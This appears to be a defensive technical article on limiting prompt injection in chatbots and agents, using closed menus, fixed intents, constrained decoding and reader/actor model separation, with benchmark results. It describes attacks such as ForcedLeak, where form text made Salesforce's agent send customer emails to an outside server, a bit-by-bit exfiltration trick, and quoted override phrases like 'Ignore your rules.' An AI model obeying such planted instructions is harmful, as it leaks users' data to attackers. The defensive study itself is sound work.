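With the summary template, a user can pick the sender and subject from a list of received emails without typing anything. But the model has to read the email to summarise it, so the prompt still includes unrestricted text that a stranger may have written. For this case, Glukhov and colleagues offer further templates for the summary itself, such as an invoice reminder with fields for the sender, invoice number and due date. An email could still mislead the model, but the fixed wording limits what the model can pass on.

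The effect of a value also depends on which program reads it. A calendar can store "ignore your previous instructions" as a meeting title and do nothing with it. If another model later reads the calendar to plan the user's week, it could follow that title as an instruction.

### Counting the retailer's submissions

Multiplying the numbers of request types, products, reasons and languages on the retailer's form gives the number of possible submissions:

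5 × 400 × 8 × 3 = 48,000

The server stores only 5 + 400 + 8 + 3 = 416 values to check submissions. If the developer forbids requests for repairs or replacement parts when the reason is a change of mind, the rule removes 2 × 400 × 1 × 3 = 2,400 possible submissions and leaves 45,600.

These 48,000 possible submissions are few compared with what a text box allows. A box that accepted exactly three characters, from the 95 printable characters in the basic computer alphabet known as ASCII, would allow 95³ = 857,375 entries. A computer could run the model on all 48,000 submissions and save the answers, which would be impossible with a normal text box.

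The count covers only what the customer submits, and the model may read other text too. If the program adds customer reviews of the table to the prompt, the model reads text written by strangers even though the form has no text box.

A field that permits more values is not always more dangerous. A field for a 12-digit reference number has a trillion possible values, but none of them can spell out a request for a poem. Developers can use the number of values to estimate how much there is to test, but to judge the risk of prompt injection, they have to ask whether any permitted value could work as an instruction.

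### How long can a list be?

A closed list can be very long. Suppose a clinic's form accepts any of 70,000 diagnosis codes, each up to seven characters long. An automaton built from the list needs at most seven steps to recognise a code, and one more to detect extra text. Adding codes takes more memory but doesn't lengthen the check. If a doctor picks the code for the wrong knee, the server will still accept it because it is on the list.

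A list of 70,000 options is too long to scroll through, so such a form needs a search box. The doctor types "knee", the page shows matching diagnoses, and the doctor chooses one. The search box accepts free text, but the developer can send that text only to the search function and pass only the chosen code to the model. If the program also passes the search text to the model as context, users can again send the model anything they type.

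OpenAI's example of a validated dropdown is a list of films on Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit. If the program copies titles from it automatically, an outsider might be able to add an entry that contains an instruction, and the server would accept it because it is on the list. The same could happen on a shopping site where outside sellers name their own products. A developer can reduce this risk by using a saved copy of the list that someone has reviewed, although new films then have to wait for the next review.

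A saved list of real film titles will still include some that read like instructions. A model that received *Stop Making Sense*, the title of a 1984 concert film, without any context could misread it as a command. Template wording such as "the user chose the film called" should make this less likely, but only a test can show whether a particular model handles such titles correctly.

Even a short list allows an enormous number of different submissions if users may choose several items. If the retailer's customers could tick any number of the 400 products, the product field alone would have 2⁴⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10¹²⁰. The server could still check each submission quickly by looking up every ticked product, but nobody could test every possible combination.

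### Why do successive menus multiply?

Instead of one form, the retailer could lead customers through a series of menus. Ten menus with five options each contain only 50 options, but a customer can take

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

different routes through them. If the program puts all the earlier choices in the prompt, the model can receive a different prompt for each route. Every single choice is as easy to check as before. The testing is what grows, by a factor of five with each new menu.

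*The Formal Semantics and Implementation of a Domain-Specific Language for Mixed-Initiative Dialogs* (Rowland and Perugini, 2025) gives a smaller example of the same growth. If a user can steer a dialogue in one of three directions at each of four points, the program must handle 3⁴ = 81 paths.

They also show how letting users choose the order of their answers increases the number of ways to complete a set of questions. Their example is a coffee order with three questions, about size, blend and type of milk. If the questions come in a fixed order, there is one way to complete them. If users can answer in any order, one question at a time, there are six. If they can also answer several questions at once, there are 13. A web form with a single submit button reduces this to one, because all the answers arrive together.

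If users could fill in the retailer's four fields in any order and grouping, they could do so in 75 ways. A program that recorded the order and grouping could therefore produce 48,000 × 75 = 3.6 million different histories. If it discards that information and always inserts the values into the same template, there are only 48,000 possible prompts.

With ten menus of five options each, discarding the order of the choices doesn't reduce the number of possible prompts, because the order is already fixed. The program has to discard some of the choices themselves. If each prompt includes only the current menu and the option just chosen, there are 50 possible prompts. If it also includes the previous choice, there are 5 for the first menu and 25 for each of the other nine, or 230 in total. Because the program discards earlier choices, a customer who chose a product in the second menu may have to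 choose it again in the seventh.

Even when menus, forms or templates limit what users can submit, the model's own replies can increase the number of possible prompts. Chat programs normally include earlier replies in the prompt, and a model can word the same reply in many ways. A developer who wants a fixed set of prompts has to leave those replies out or restrict them to pre-approved answers.

### What does one open field change?

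Suppose the retailer adds a box labelled "Anything else we should know?" with a limit of 200 characters. A customer can fill it in 95²⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁹⁵, using the same 95 characters as before. Combined with the four menus, the form now allows about 10⁴⁰⁰ submissions. The server can still check the length and the characters in one pass, but a note about a broken doorbell and a request for a bolognese recipe would both pass that check.

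A lower length limit gives attackers less room, but "Ignore your rules." is only 18 characters long and would still pass the check. Whether such a crude instruction would work depends on the model.

An open text field can also weaken limits on the model's replies. Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme case where the system permits only two replies, such as "yes" and "no". A user tells the model to prepare a forbidden text, convert it to ones and zeros, and reply "yes" if the first digit is a one. The user then asks for the second digit, and so on. At eight digits per character, a 500-character text takes 4,000 requests. The attack requires a model that can do the conversion reliably, which Glukhov and colleagues thought GPT-4 would struggle with in 2023. The attacker also needs somewhere to type the instructions, which a form made only of menus doesn't provide.

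The software company Salesforce faced a more practical attack in 2025. Its Agentforce product lets businesses run AI agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out tasks with tools. Its Web-to-Lead feature creates web forms where people such as conference attendees can leave their details. Salesforce saves these details in the business's customer database, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that the form's Description field accepts up to 42,000 characters.

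Researchers at the security company Noma found that they could put instructions in such a form, and they named the attack ForcedLeak. The instructions stayed in the database as ordinary customer data until an employee asked Agentforce to process the entry. The agent then followed both the employee's request and the hidden instructions. In the demonstration, the instructions were to collect email addresses from the database and send them in a request to an outside server.

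Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce's allowlist of web domains included one whose registration had expired. An attacker could have bought the domain cheaply and received the data there unnoticed. The flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. SecurityWeek's headline mentions data theft, but its article describes only the researchers' demonstration.

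Noma reported the problem in July 2025 and published it on 25 September. By then Salesforce had regained control of the expired domain and stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that from 8 September administrators had to list every external domain that their agents needed. In August, Salesforce's *Security Advisories* had also announced that people would have to confirm several of the agents' standard actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. These changes limit what an agent can do after it reads a hostile entry, but not what a stranger can write in the form.

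Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes another Agentforce flaw, in which instructions in a public form could make the agent email customer data out. A list of trusted web addresses would not, by itself, close that route. Microsoft fixed a similar flaw in Copilot, in which text in a SharePoint form could make the system email customer data to an attacker. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520*, the public record of the Microsoft flaw, classifies it as command injection, a category that also covers flaws in software without a language model.

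A business could replace the Description field with a menu from which customers choose the products that interest them. Names and company names would still be open fields, since no developer can list them all in advance. But the model may not need to read them. An agent can draft a reply that begins "Dear [Name]", and ordinary code can fill in the name before sending the reply.

Fixed options can't replace the customer's message if sales staff want the agent to summarise what the customer wrote. A model then has to read the customer's own words, and the developer has to limit what that model can do with them.

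## What changes when users type freely but the system has only fixed intents?

If the furniture retailer keeps its text box, it can still decide in advance everything the chatbot may do with a message. A program matches the customer's words to one of a fixed list of intents, fills the slots that intent needs, and runs code a developer wrote for that case. Voice assistants and support bots worked this way in the 2010s. The component that interprets the words has changed most since then.

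### How did older chatbots match words to intents?

Many developers used services such as Google's Dialogflow and Amazon Lex. *Dialog-based Automation of Decision Making in Processes* (Estrada-Torres, del-Río-Ortega and Resinas, 2021) describes the usual parts. For each intent, the developer supplies training phrases, which are examples of how users might express it. An entity defines the kind of value that a slot accepts. The service has ready-made entities for dates and numbers, and the developer can add others as lists of values with synonyms, so that "ok" and "correct" both count as "yes". The service also keeps track of the conversation and, after the chatbot asks for an order number, favours intents that expect one.

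A classifier trained on the phrases estimates the probability P(y | u) of each intent y given a message u, then picks the most probable intent. If that probability is below a threshold, the chatbot can give a fallback reply such as "Sorry, I can't help with that."

*Building a Legal Dialogue System* (Sharma, Russell-Rose and colleagues, 2021) describes a law firm's chatbot built in Lex with 58 intents. Requests to check a contract and requests to write one needed separate intents because they can sound alike but concern different services. After choosing an intent, the chatbot took its reply from a set prepared with the help of legal experts.

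The chatbot classified 93.69% of 333 test sentences correctly. But Sharma and colleagues had added sentences to the test set because an earlier version got them right, and had removed requests for services the chatbot didn't cover. The chatbot would probably have made more errors with real customers.

A large language model can do the same job without training phrases. The developer lists the intents in the prompt, with a short description of each, and asks the model to choose one. To test how much this helps with new lists, Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents in CLINC150 in half, as if they belonged to two applications. RoBERTa, trained on the first half, scored 96.8% there and 0% on the second, because it could only return labels from its training. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 94% on each half when given the relevant list.

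The retailer could therefore add an intent for assembly help by editing a prompt. Older classifiers can still work better for a narrow service that rarely changes. On a set of flight enquiries, RoBERTa scored 95.9% and Haiku 84.1%, though part of the gap came from awkward combined labels such as "flight and airfare".

### From typed words to a fixed action

Suppose a customer types: "hi the oak table came with a big crack in the top, can i swap it for another one?" The program sends this to a model with the list of intents, the slots for each intent and their permitted values. The model returns a short record:

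`{"intent": "exchange", "product": "T207", "reason": "R1", "order": null}`

The model has interpreted "swap" as an exchange and "came with a big crack" as "arrived damaged" (R1). The program then checks each value against the same lists that the retailer's form used. The order number is missing, so the program looks up the logged-in customer's orders and finds two that include the table. It shows both as buttons, and the customer presses one.

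Next, the program fills in a fixed sentence: "Exchange the oak table from order KD204418 because it arrived damaged?" If the customer presses "Yes", ordinary code books the exchange and displays a reply that the retailer's staff wrote, with the collection date filled in.

One model read the customer's sentence, and no other part of the system received it. If the customer had also asked for a poem about the crack, the record would have had no slot for the poem. If the retailer adds a slot for a note to the courier, the model could put the poem there, because that slot accepts any text.

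### The model as a switch

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare their action-selector pattern to a switch statement operated by a language model. An ordinary switch statement compares a value with a list of cases and runs the instructions for the case that matches exactly. A language model can match "can i swap it" to the exchange case even though the developer never wrote those words.

The pattern also requires that the results of an action never return to the model. If the order lookup finds a delivery note with a hidden instruction, the customer may see the note, but the model doesn't read it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider such a system immune to injections in the data its actions retrieve. They also note that in an assistant that searches a user's computer, fixed commands would shift most of the work to whoever designs them and lose most of the model's ability to search by meaning.

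Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose the context-minimization pattern against injections in the customer's own message, which is deleted before a model writes the reply. In their example, a customer asks for a quote on a new car and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query for current offers. The program then deletes the customer's message, so the model that presents the offers never sees the instruction.

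Deleting the message isn't always enough. In another of their examples, a model summarises a patient's symptoms, a database or a doctor supplies a diagnosis, and the model explains the diagnosis to the patient. An injection could survive in the summary, because the model wrote the summary while reading the patient's message. A stricter version deletes the summary too, but then the explanation can't respond to anything the patient said.

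### Three designs for the furniture chatbot

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply these ideas to the furniture retailer's chatbot. They worry about embarrassing screenshots, and also about an attacker who persuades a customer to paste in a malicious prompt. The chatbot could then look up the customer's data and put it in a link that sends the data to the attacker.

The first design places a topic classifier in front of the chatbot. It is expected to cause some false refusals but no severe loss of usefulness. However, the classifier makes one yes-or-no decision about the whole message, so it may accept a message that is only partly about furniture. If a user asks "How wide is the Foo sofa, and how do I make bolognese?", the chatbot may answer both questions.

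The second is a form of the action-selector pattern. Developers list the requests that an honest customer might make, and the program checks whether a new message is close enough to one of them. It converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this design to block honest requests that the developers didn't think of and that resemble nothing on the list. An attacker could still word a message so that its embedding is close to that of a listed request. The researchers consider this tolerable because "presumably all the requests in the allowlist are safe to execute".

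That reasoning works only if the program executes the listed request. If it uses the list as a filter and then passes on the customer's own wording, it also passes on anything else in the message.

The third design adds context minimization for cases where a model has to summarise or format the result. The model receives a cleaned-up request and the result, but not the customer's original message, so an instruction in that message can't make the model format the answer as a malicious link. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't separately assess how useful the design is here, but they call it "somewhat inflexible" for a similar chatbot that shows passages from medicine leaflets.

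All these verdicts are the authors' judgements. They didn't measure how many honest requests each design would block or how many attacks would succeed.

### What if the model picks the wrong action?

The classifier still makes mistakes, but each mistake now selects the wrong item on the list. Someone who asks about delivery and gets the opening hours can ask again. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' furniture chatbot can also cancel orders, though, and it isn't safe for a misclassified message to trigger a cancellation.

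Suppose a customer writes, "Please cancel Tuesday's fitting, I'll put the wardrobe together myself." She wants to cancel the installation, but the model picks "cancel order". The wardrobe was made to order, and a new one takes ten weeks. Nobody attacked the system, and every value it handled was on a list of allowed values.

The login checks that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend would stop someone from cancelling a stranger's order. But they wouldn't help this customer, because she is allowed to cancel her own wardrobe order.

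A confirmation message might help her, but it has to state what the program is about to do and the values it will use, such as "Cancel order KD204418 (wardrobe, £640)? We will also cancel the delivery." If the message only asked "Shall I go ahead?", someone thinking about the fitting would say yes.

The program also has to interpret the answer correctly. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation* reports that in 2018 an Amazon Echo, a speaker that runs Alexa, recorded a couple's conversation and sent it to an employee of the husband, who sent them the sound file. According to Amazon's explanation, which Fortune (2018) printed, the device woke up because a word sounded like "Alexa", then interpreted the conversation as a request to send a message. It asked "To whom?" and matched background talk to a name in the contact list. It then asked whether the name was right and interpreted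 more background talk as "right".

Sending a message was a listed action, and the recipient came from a closed list. The confirmation failed because the system had to interpret it in the same way as the request. A confirmation button would have been safer, though less convenient on a speaker. Amazon called the episode very rare.

Confirming everything has its own cost. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that people who find the questions annoying may stop reading them. The retailer therefore needs a rule for when to ask. Let p be the probability that the model has chosen correctly, L the loss from a wrong action, and c the cost of bothering the customer. Acting without asking makes sense only if

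(1 − p) × L < c

If a wrong cancellation costs £100 and asking a question costs the equivalent of £0.10, the chatbot should cancel without asking only when the probability that it has understood the request correctly is above 99.9%. The loss from giving opening hours by mistake is close to zero, so the chatbot never needs to ask before giving them.

The rule depends on an accurate value of p, which models don't always give. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, tested models that choose among options for a program to act on. They read the probabilities that the open model Gemma-4-31B gave to 150 intents. The model chose the right intent for 94.0% of in-scope requests, but it gave its choice a probability of at least 99.9% in 96% of cases, so it would hardly ever ask under the retailer's rule.

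Asking customers to confirm every cancellation is simpler. The retailer could also hold each cancellation for an hour and email the customer a link to undo it, which would help those who pressed "Yes" without reading.

Clear names for the intents may prevent some of these errors. Rafe and Das swapped the names of the two options in yes-or-no questions but left each option's description in place. On one set of workflow questions, this changed 50.5% of the answers from Jev, a commercial model built for such choices, and 17.2% of Gemma's. These weren't intent lists, but the result suggests that a model could choose wrongly when an intent is named "cancel" but described as "cancels the installation only".

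### What happens to requests that match no intent?

OffTopicEval measured whether chatbots refuse off-topic questions. If a system with fixed intents fails to recognize an off-topic question, it gives an irrelevant answer or starts the wrong action. For example, it could start a return in response to "Do you take old sofas away?"

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, created CLINC150 because most earlier collections contained no out-of-scope requests. They paid people online to write requests and made the out-of-scope ones, such as "how are my sports teams doing", similar in style to the rest. Writing these was surprisingly hard, and only about 69% of the requests meant to be out of scope were.

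Larson and colleagues tried to catch requests that matched none of the system's intents by training the classifier on an extra "out of scope" intent, rejecting any choice below a probability threshold, or first using a separate classifier to decide whether the request was in scope. BERT, a language model from 2018, picked the right intent for about 96% of in-scope requests, but no system recognised more than 66% of the out-of-scope ones. They considered missing an out-of-scope request worse than rejecting an in-scope one, because a miss leads to a completely wrong response, while a rejection leads to a fallback message that invites the user to try again.

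Language models have improved on this, and Haiku's 85.6% in Rodrigues and Vas's test is well above the 2019 results. Rafe and Das used 600 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope requests from the same collection and varied how many intents the models had to choose from. The last column below comes from their test with all 150 intents plus an explicit "out of scope" option.

| Model (%) | Correct, 5 intents | Correct, 20 intents | Correct, 50 intents | Correct, 150 intents | Out-of-scope requests recognised |
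|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 99.0 | 97.5 | 95.7 | 91.3 | 58.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.5 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 94.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.5 | 98.2 | 95.2 | 91.2 | 86.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.8 | 96.2 | 86.2 | 78.2 | 30 or less |

A short list of intents is clearly easier to work with, which helps the retailer because it may need only a dozen. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found the same in transcripts of group conversations, where shortening the list raised the overall accuracy of two language models by 8% to 12%.

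Dividing a long list of intents into stages can make classification less accurate. When Rafe and Das had Jev choose one of ten subject areas and then one of that area's fifteen intents, its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 67.3%, mostly because it chose the wrong area.

The explicit option also helps. With only a probability threshold, set to keep errors on in-scope requests near 5%, Jev accepted 31.0% of the out-of-scope requests. With both the option and a threshold, it accepted 19.5% while still handling 92.5% of the in-scope requests. The same change cut Qwen3.6-27B's acceptance of out-of-scope requests from 16.5% to 3.5%. The models in the table are far from the largest available, so stronger ones may do better. But CLINC150 has been public since 2019, and newer models may have seen its requests in training.

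Messages from real customers are harder to classify. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses messages from live chatbots, including those of a mattress shop and a seller of fitness supplements. A small classifier handles the messages that resemble its training data. It sends the others to a language model with its three best guesses at the intent, and the model can pick one or answer "out of scope".

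Zaera and colleagues trained the language model to recognize out-of-scope messages without using any real ones. They took an ordinary request, paired it with three intents that didn't fit, and labelled "out of scope" as the right answer. Developers of a new chatbot could use the same method.

On the mattress shop's messages, the system chose the right intent for 75.9% of in-scope requests and recognised 84.0% of the out-of-scope ones. For the supplement seller, the figures were 83.0% and 74.4%. The language model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small and dated, so these results aren't an upper limit. Still, they are a better guide to a shop's traffic than results on sentences written for a benchmark.

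They also tested the method on 6,492 messages from their company's own booking system. When every message went to the language model, the training raised the share of out-of-scope requests it recognised from 40.3% to 69.8%. But only about half of the messages the model labelled as out of scope were. Larson and colleagues are right that an unnecessary fallback does less harm than a wrong cancellation, but it may still frustrate a customer who has explained the cracked table three times.

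### Can a table generate the intents?

Someone has to decide which intents and slots to include. Where a company already has written rules for a decision, a developer can derive them from those rules. Estrada-Torres and colleagues do this with decision tables in DMN, a standard notation for business rules. One of their examples gives a bank customer's risk category:

| Existing customer | Risk score | Credit score | Risk category |
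|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 120 or less | any | Low |
| Yes | over 120 | under 600 | High |
| Yes | over 120 | 600 to 625 | Medium |
| Yes | over 120 | over 625 | Low |
| No | 100 or less | under 580 | High |
| No | 100 or less | 580 to 600 | Medium |
| No | 100 or less | over 600 | Low |
| No | over 100 | any | High |

Their method creates one intent to recognise requests for the decision, such as "What is the risk category of an existing customer?", and one for each of the three inputs, to recognise answers to the chatbot's questions. The column types determine the entities. A text generator produces the training phrases by combining the names of the decision and its inputs in different orders. Every chatbot also has the same four intents for greetings, goodbyes, help and missing values.

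The table also determines which questions the chatbot asks. After each message, the program asks for the first missing input that could change the result. For an existing customer with a risk score of 50, the chatbot can answer "low" without asking for the credit score, but it has to ask for it if a new customer has the same risk score.

The table therefore specifies what the chatbot decides. Each combination of inputs matches exactly one of the eight rules, and a program can check the table for gaps or overlaps. Estrada-Torres and colleagues leave this check to existing tools and assume that the table is correct. The retailer could write its returns policy the same way, with columns for the reason, the days since delivery and whether the item was made to order.

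In a pilot, 17 people from universities and industry tried the chatbots. About 80% thought the chatbot had asked the right questions, but only 47% found the conversation fluent. The pilot collected only opinions, and from a small group, so it doesn't show how often the chatbots understood people correctly.

The table can't settle that either, because it defines results for values, not sentences. Suppose a bank employee asks about "a new customer with a score of 590". If the chatbot takes 590 as the risk score, the table gives "high" at once. If it takes 590 as the credit score and the risk score is 80, the answer is "medium". Both answers follow the table, and the employee can spot a mistake only if the chatbot states which score it took 590 to be.

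## What does a fixed output schema guarantee, and what does it cost?

A system with fixed intents needs the model to return a record that ordinary code can read. The developer can ask for one in the prompt, but the model may still put a sentence in front of it, leave out a bracket or invent a delivery status that isn't allowed. Constrained decoding prevents these mistakes while the model is writing. It guarantees the form of the record, but the values can still be wrong.

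### How does constrained decoding work?

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Constrained decoding removes some of the tokens before the program picks one.

Suppose the retailer wants a model to read the notes that warehouse staff and couriers write about an order and report its status as "out for delivery", "delivered" or "delayed". The developer lists these statuses in an output schema, and software turns the schema into a finite automaton, like the one that checked order numbers. Because a token can be several characters long, the software also works out which tokens fit each state of the automaton. At the start it might allow "out" and "del", since two of the statuses begin with "del". After "del" it would allow "ivered" and "ayed".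 If records can nest inside other records to any depth, the software needs a grammar and extra memory, for the same reason that HTML does.

At each step, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the rule, which in simpler notation is

P′(s) = P(s) / Z if the schema permits token s, and 0 if it doesn't.

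P(s) is the model's own probability for s, given everything before it, and Z is the total probability of all the permitted tokens.

Suppose the next field records whether someone must be at home to sign for the parcel, and the schema permits only "yes" and "no". The model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.7, "yes" 0.2 and "no" 0.1. The schema excludes "Sure", so its probability becomes 0 and Z is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Dividing by Z gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67 and "no" 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 0.33.

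The software then moves the automaton to its next state and repeats the process. It lets the model stop only in an accepting state, so every finished record matches the schema. But if the model reaches its maximum length in the middle of a long text field, the program receives an incomplete record and has to throw it away.

A program can also build a new schema for each request. When a customer wants to return something, the schema can list only that customer's orders, so the model cannot name anyone else's.

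### Why can a valid answer be wrong?

In the example, the model's most likely first word was "Sure". Without the schema, it might have written "Sure, let me check" and ended by answering that nobody needs to sign. The schema forces it to answer "yes" or "no" immediately, and the 0.67 for "yes" means only that "yes" was twice as likely as "no" to be the first word.

A schema causes worse problems when the developer forgets to list a value. Suppose a customer's lamp is out of stock, but the schema doesn't include that status. The model gives "out" a probability of 60% and "delayed" 40%. After "out", it gives "of stock" 90% and "for delivery" 10%. Without the schema, it would report "out of stock" 54% of the time, "delayed" 40% and "out for delivery" 6%. With the schema, it still starts with "out" 60% of the time, but the only permitted continuation is "for delivery", so "out for delivery" rises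 from 6% of answers to 60% and becomes the most common one.

The software masks one token at a time without looking ahead. If it could compare whole answers, it would rescale 6% and 40% to about 13% and 87%, and the output would usually be "delayed". That answer would be better for the customer, though it still wouldn't be true.

Without constrained decoding, "out of stock" would have failed the program's check, and the program could have passed the order to staff. Instead, the check succeeds, and the customer waits at home for a lamp that is out of stock. The list of statuses therefore needs an entry such as "other", for the same reason that a list of intents needs "none of these".

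### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Developers can also use a schema to control what one model passes to another. Reviews, emails and customers' notes can contain injected instructions, and a model that reads them while it has access to tools may carry those instructions out. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between a reading model, which handles the untrusted text but has no tools, and an acting model, which has the tools but never sees the text.

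The division protects the acting model only if the reading model can't pass on the attacker's words. If the reading model can reply in free text, an injection can cause it to copy further instructions into its reply. A schema with only closed fields leaves no place for such instructions.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to find a month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and also sends the email, instructions in a malicious file can make it send other documents to the attacker. In their safer design, a separate model reads each file and returns only true or false, depending on whether the file contains an invoice. An attacker can then only get the malicious file counted as an invoice, which they could also have done by supplying a real one.

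OpenAI gives similar advice in its safety guide for Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents from several steps. It advises developers to take only specific structured fields, such as enums or validated JSON, from outside input. Enums are stricter than validated JSON, because a valid JSON record can include a text field containing a whole email. OpenAI also advises developers to keep untrusted text out of developer messages, since models give those messages priority.

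In the medical chatbot from the previous section, an injection could survive in the model's summary of the patient's symptoms, but without the summary the chatbot could not tailor its explanation to the patient. Another design by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues replaces the summary with a structured record that has no free text. The record might contain a symptom from a list, a duration in days, a severity from 1 to 10, and a yes or no for fever.

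They judge that this leaves no room for an injection in the summary and keeps most of the chatbot's usefulness, "assuming symptoms can be described in a rigid format". Three days of fever fits the record easily. But if a patient notices that her headaches come only on the days she works in the basement, the record probably has no field for that important detail.

### What did typed fields achieve in tests?

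Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built and tested three agents on this principle. The reading model may return whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, choices from a list of strings that the developer has vetted, or a record combining several of these. Free text can reach the acting model only in a sealed variable, which that model can pass to a tool but not read.

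They also limit the length of lists, because a long list of numbers could encode a message. A single large integer could too (200 digits have room for about 83 characters at eight bits each), so the developer should give every number a range.

The first agent shops in a simulated online store with about 1.2 million products, where an attacker has added an injection to a product review. The reading model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The acting model sees the number of reviews and the median of each score. A median also limits the influence of any single hostile review.

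The second agent arranges meetings by email. The reading model converts the other person's emails into a list of time slots, and the acting model compares those slots with the user's calendar. The attacker used emails to ask for everything in that calendar.

The third fixes software bugs, working from 180 real bug reports. Its record contains the type of bug, the likely size of the repair and a list of suspicious places in the code, each given as a file number, a first line and a last line. Another model drafts three repair plans from this record. A judge that has read the original report compares the plans, but it can return only the number of the best one.

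| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks successful, undefended | Attacks successful, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros alone are weak evidence, since the researchers tried only one injection text on each agent. The design is the better argument, because the acting model never receives the attacker's words, however clever their phrasing.

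The drop in performance depended on how much of the text's meaning fitted into the record. A time slot contains nearly everything that a calendar agent needs from an email. A bug report explains what went wrong and what the programmer expected to happen, and line numbers can't replace that explanation. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss of 23 percentage points to this. They also needed considerable testing to find a suitable record for the bug-fixing agent. The shopping result is weaker evidence about the drop in performance, because the undefended agent already failed almost four times out of five.

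### How do CaMeL and FIDES control what an agent does?

Some tasks don't require the acting model to learn anything from the untrusted text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system suited to these tasks. The acting model writes a complete program before the system reads any untrusted data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it would write a program that reads the calendar, uses a model without tools to format the entries, and emails the result to the boss. An injection in a calendar entry can change the text of the email, but it can't change the recipient or add another step. Security policies further restrict what the program may do.

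Jacob and colleagues point out that CaMeL returns no content from the reading model to the acting model. That is a problem when the next step depends on what is in the text, as it does for the bug-fixing agent.

FIDES, which Microsoft researchers developed, allows a little information back. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how it attaches labels to every piece of data, one showing whether the data is trusted and another showing who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

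Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. The policy can, for example, forbid a bank transfer if untrusted text could have influenced the decision to make it. FIDES stores untrusted results in variables that the acting model can't read, because if the model read a single untrusted email, everything that followed would be untrusted too.

The acting model can query a separate reading model about a hidden variable, but must specify the type of the answer. FIDES adds that type to the label. It ranks types by how much information they can hold, with true or false at the bottom, lists of choices above it and free text at the top. A policy can then accept an untrusted true or false where it would reject untrusted text.

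Suppose the user says, "Read my last three emails, and if one of them asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar." The acting model stores the emails in a variable it can't read and has the reading model check whether they include a meeting request. The acting model receives only the answer "true", then has the reading model extract the details into another hidden variable, which it passes to the calendar tool. A hostile email could make the agent create an unwanted meeting, but not forward the user's inbox.

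Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and 36 injection tasks. Injections succeeded 152 times against a basic agent running on GPT-4o and 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. With the checks on, no injection succeeded against either agent, so the agents are better compared by how much work each could still do without an attack.

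| Tasks completed, GPT-4o (%) | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent, policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With the four settings weighted equally, the checks cut the basic agent's average from 84% to 42%, while FIDES with checks averaged 50%. Some failures were intentional, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the behavior an injection exploits.

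Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing the variables. Replacing it with OpenAI's o1 raised the share of travel tasks FIDES completed under the policy checks from 41% to 68%, and its average lead over the basic agent from 8% to 16%. Both models are now old, so current ones may well lose less performance.

These results measure the effect of labels and hidden variables, not output schemas. The version that Costa and colleagues evaluated left out constrained decoding because they found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. Jacob and colleagues' three agents are the better evidence on typed fields. AgentDojo also treats the user as trustworthy, so it tests whether an outsider can hijack the agent, but not whether a customer can get a furniture chatbot to write a poem.

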